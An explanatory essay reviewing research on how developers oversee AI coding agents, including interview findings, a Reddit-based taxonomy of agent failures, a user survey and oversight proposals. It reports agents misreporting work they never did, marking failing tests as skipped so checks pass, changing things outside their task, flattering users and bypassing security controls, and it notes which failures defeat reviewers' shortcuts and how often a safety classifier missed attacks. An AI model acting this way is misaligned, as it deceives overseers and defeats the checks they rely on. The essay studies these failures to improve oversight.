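To find out how developers oversee agents, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 of the 17 used agents every day. The researchers grouped their answers into four kinds of oversight work:

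| Kind of work | When | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before giving the task | Write standing instructions, set permissions, list what the agent must never delete |
| Co-planning | Before the agent starts | Draft a plan with the agent, divide the task into small pieces, write a crucial part of the code themselves |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Look over its actions and reasoning, stop it if necessary |
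| Post hoc review | After it finishes | Read the code, run tests, ask for corrections |

The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so these categories partly reflect the questions. Still, the answers show that much of the oversight happens before the agent starts.

The developers rarely monitored agents live, and most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through often didn't work. One developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. The researchers think live monitoring was rare because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. This may have changed as people have begun leaving agents running for longer.

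Co-planning took more effort. One developer had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone because it would make a technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. Small tasks left the agent fewer decisions to make and were easier to test. But developers didn't always know how much detail an agent needed, or when giving the detail would take longer than doing the job themselves.

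*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on whether this effort is worthwhile when agents are used as everyday assistants. Users take part in planning, execution or neither. The hypotheses are that involvement at either stage will improve the results and help people judge how far to trust the agent, because they can find and correct mistakes. This depends on users recognizing the mistakes, and a wrong plan can look plausible. A user who approves one may then trust the agent more than they should.

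In the interviews, developers talked mostly about reviewing finished work. They found an agent's code harder to follow than their own, much as operators who have only watched a process find it harder to take over. Every correction also gave them more to check, because the agent might have changed something else while fixing the reported problem. How carefully they reviewed depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another let the agent work freely on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

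To save time, developers also used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, summaries and explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One of them shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line but could judge only whether the code looked right. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything. Whether the shortcuts are safe depends on how agents fail.

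### The failures that users notice

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, excluding simple lack of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They developed categories by hand, then used a language model to search for missing categories and classify all the posts. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The failures fall into 23 types in seven groups.

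| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | The agent keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | It ignores an instruction or departs from the plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports an action that it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | It changes things outside the task | 15.7% |
| Social norms | It sounds more certain than it should | 6.8% |
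| Exposure of information | It reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimization | It passes a check without doing the job | 1.9% |

These are shares of complaints on Reddit, so a user can't use them to estimate how likely each failure is. The posts come mostly from programmers, who have more reason to write about an annoying failure than an ordinary day. In a comparison with human judgements, the classifier was usually right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

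The list includes a failure that would defeat each of the developers' shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Failure that defeats it | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as an account of the work | The agent departs from the expected or agreed course | 11.5% |
| Treat passing tests as proof | The agent passes the check without doing the job | 1.9% |
| Skim the summary | The agent reports work that it didn't do | 10.3% |
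| Trust it on unfamiliar subjects | The agent sounds too certain | 3.6% |

In one case, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped. A developer who looked only at the test results could easily have accepted the work. The low share of such reports is weak evidence that these cases are rare, because people can only report the ones they discover.

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios about five of the 23 types of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable each one would be. Participants tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability across the 23 types. They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious failures and the hardest to notice.

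These ratings are opinions about how easy failures are to notice, not measurements of whether people would catch them. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Of the 17 who rated deceptive optimization, 4 said they had experienced it, while 15 of 17 said they had met an agent that gave in to them against the evidence. Users can see flattery in an agent's reply but may never discover a disabled test, so the survey probably understates the less visible failures. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as easier to notice and less serious, but this finding has the same problem, because those who had experienced it without noticing would not have known to say so.

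### Where the comparison breaks down

Findings about attention seem to carry over best. People approve routine requests too readily, whether from a flight computer or a coding agent. The pilots Olson and Sarter studied had particular trouble when the automation did more than they expected, and in 7.5% of the failures reported on Reddit, the agent went beyond its task. AI agents differ from classical automation in four ways that make supervision harder and one that often makes it easier.

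**People instruct AI agents in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed set of plays.** The Playbook prototype could not finish a plan until the operator had supplied essentials such as the target, but an agent can start on an incomplete instruction and fill the gaps itself. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent might hard-code the stop when the developer wanted its length to be adjustable.

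When an interface has no play for a task, the operator is warned that the automation may not be able to do it. Ordinary language also removes this warning, because an agent accepts almost any request and starts tasks it handles badly as smoothly as those it handles well.

**The user and the AI agent have no verified task model in common.** The Playbook's planner used the same task hierarchy as the operator, but a language model's plan is only text. The agent may carry out a step differently from how the user understood it, and it can later depart from the plan.

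*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how managers work with staff. A manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, and correct them in conversation. An agent can also give a good answer, but the conversation may not change how it later behaves. Some developers respond by writing a detailed specification before the agent produces any code. This gives them something like a task model for a single job, but they still have to check that the agent follows it.

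**The agent may misreport its own work.** Older automation could also give false reassurance, like the green "OK" light in the complacency experiments. But that light had one fixed meaning, and a gauge showed the system's actual state. An agent writes a new explanation to fit each request. One Reddit user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it reported that it had.

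*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its internal state, so reading the agent's reasoning doesn't solve this problem. The user needs evidence from a source other than the agent, such as a list of changed files from version control, the software that records every change to a project.

**Agents can write more than people have time to review.** In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. Reading that once at 240 words a minute would take 10 minutes, before any checking. In expert sessions the average was 3,200 words, so the people best able to check the work also had more of it to check. Drone operators also have limited time for checking, but a drone doesn't usually send back several pages that might contain a mistake on any line.

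Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. When the work affects other teams, the engineer goes back to reviewing each action. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it requires knowing in advance which work is risky.

**Mistakes are often reversible.** A developer can usually pause an agent without causing an accident, and version control can restore the earlier code. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' survey described discarding all of an agent's changes and making the fix by hand, and rated the failure as only slightly serious. Findings about vetoes that come too late therefore matter less for this kind of work, but they still matter when an agent deletes a live database, sends an email or spends money.

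### Proposals and the evidence for them

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rules for delegation by people and by agents that pass work to other agents. Under their central rule, *contract-first decomposition*, the delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to check the result. If a result is too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the delegator divides the task into smaller parts until each can be checked, for example with an automated test.

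The rest of the proposal builds on this rule:

- **Monitoring:** the parties agree beforehand on how often the agent reports and what the delegator can inspect.
- **Permissions:** for risky work, an agent gets access only to what the task needs and only while it lasts. If it passes on part of the task, it passes on only the permissions which that part requires.
- **Failures:** if a mistake is reversible, the system may automatically give the work to another agent. If an important action can't be undone, the system stops or calls a person.
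- **Completion:** the task ends only when someone or something has verified the result.

Tomašev and colleagues also accept that all this takes effort, so short, predictable and unimportant tasks should skip most of it.

Checking is harder when agents delegate to each other. If agent A gives work to B, and B passes part of it to C, A may be unable to observe C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report. The signature proves who sent the report, but not that it is true. A therefore has to trust B's ability to check C, which they suggest an independent party could certify.

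Contract-first decomposition should discourage people from accepting work they can't check. But the check has to be outside the agent's control, or the agent may skip the tests. One developer in the interviews argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. People would then oversee the agent by deciding what the tests should cover.

Even good checks on every part of an agent's work can miss a problem with the whole. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, either because the time is taken or because the request came at short notice. After a week, however, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision. The professor would object to this pattern, even though each refusal would pass a test on its own.

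They propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which a person sets the conditions for the agent's work before it starts. These conditions, which they call a *normative agenda*, are the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the circumstances in which it must ask a person. The professor's agenda might state that supervising students is a priority and require the agent to ask if it has declined several students in a week. Afterwards, the professor examines the record and revises the agenda.

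Baum and colleagues base this partly on Sheridan's account of supervisory control. They argue that continuous monitoring would remove the benefit of an autonomous agent, so the supervisor has to shift effort to planning and instructing beforehand and learning afterwards. They don't expect anyone to foresee every problem, so the agenda changes with experience. But to revise it, someone has to notice the pattern in a long record of small decisions, so time for review is still short.

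Both proposals are theoretical, and neither comes with an experiment showing that supervisors who use it catch more failures. Feng and colleagues' proposed test of autonomy also needs to be tried out. It would run an agent without help, then increase user involvement until the agent reached a set score. The test could give the same autonomy level to an agent designed to consult the user and an agent that needs help because it is bad at the task, although Feng and colleagues want to keep autonomy separate from capability.

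Auto mode puts one part of these ideas into practice. Its classifier limits what the agent may do, and Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Besides the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier. Anthropic improved it in response, and the share of these artificial attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These tests support using automatic checks for dangerous commands, but they don't show that the classifier can recognize a harmless command that serves the wrong purpose. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

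Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research up to August 2026 and found weaker evidence that people can verify agents' work or recover from agents' mistakes than that agents can act in more places. They recommend widening an agent's powers only where there is evidence for both. Mittal and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Of 214 influential papers, benchmarks, workshops and other signs of established research on the 23 types of failure they examined, only 20 concerned agents acting for a user.

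Mittal and colleagues suggest letting users preview a whole task in a dry run, grouping the agent's actions by goal, and showing screenshots or recordings as evidence of what it did. Researchers could test these displays much as Anthropic tested approval prompts, by planting a false report or a departure from the plan and counting how many users notice.
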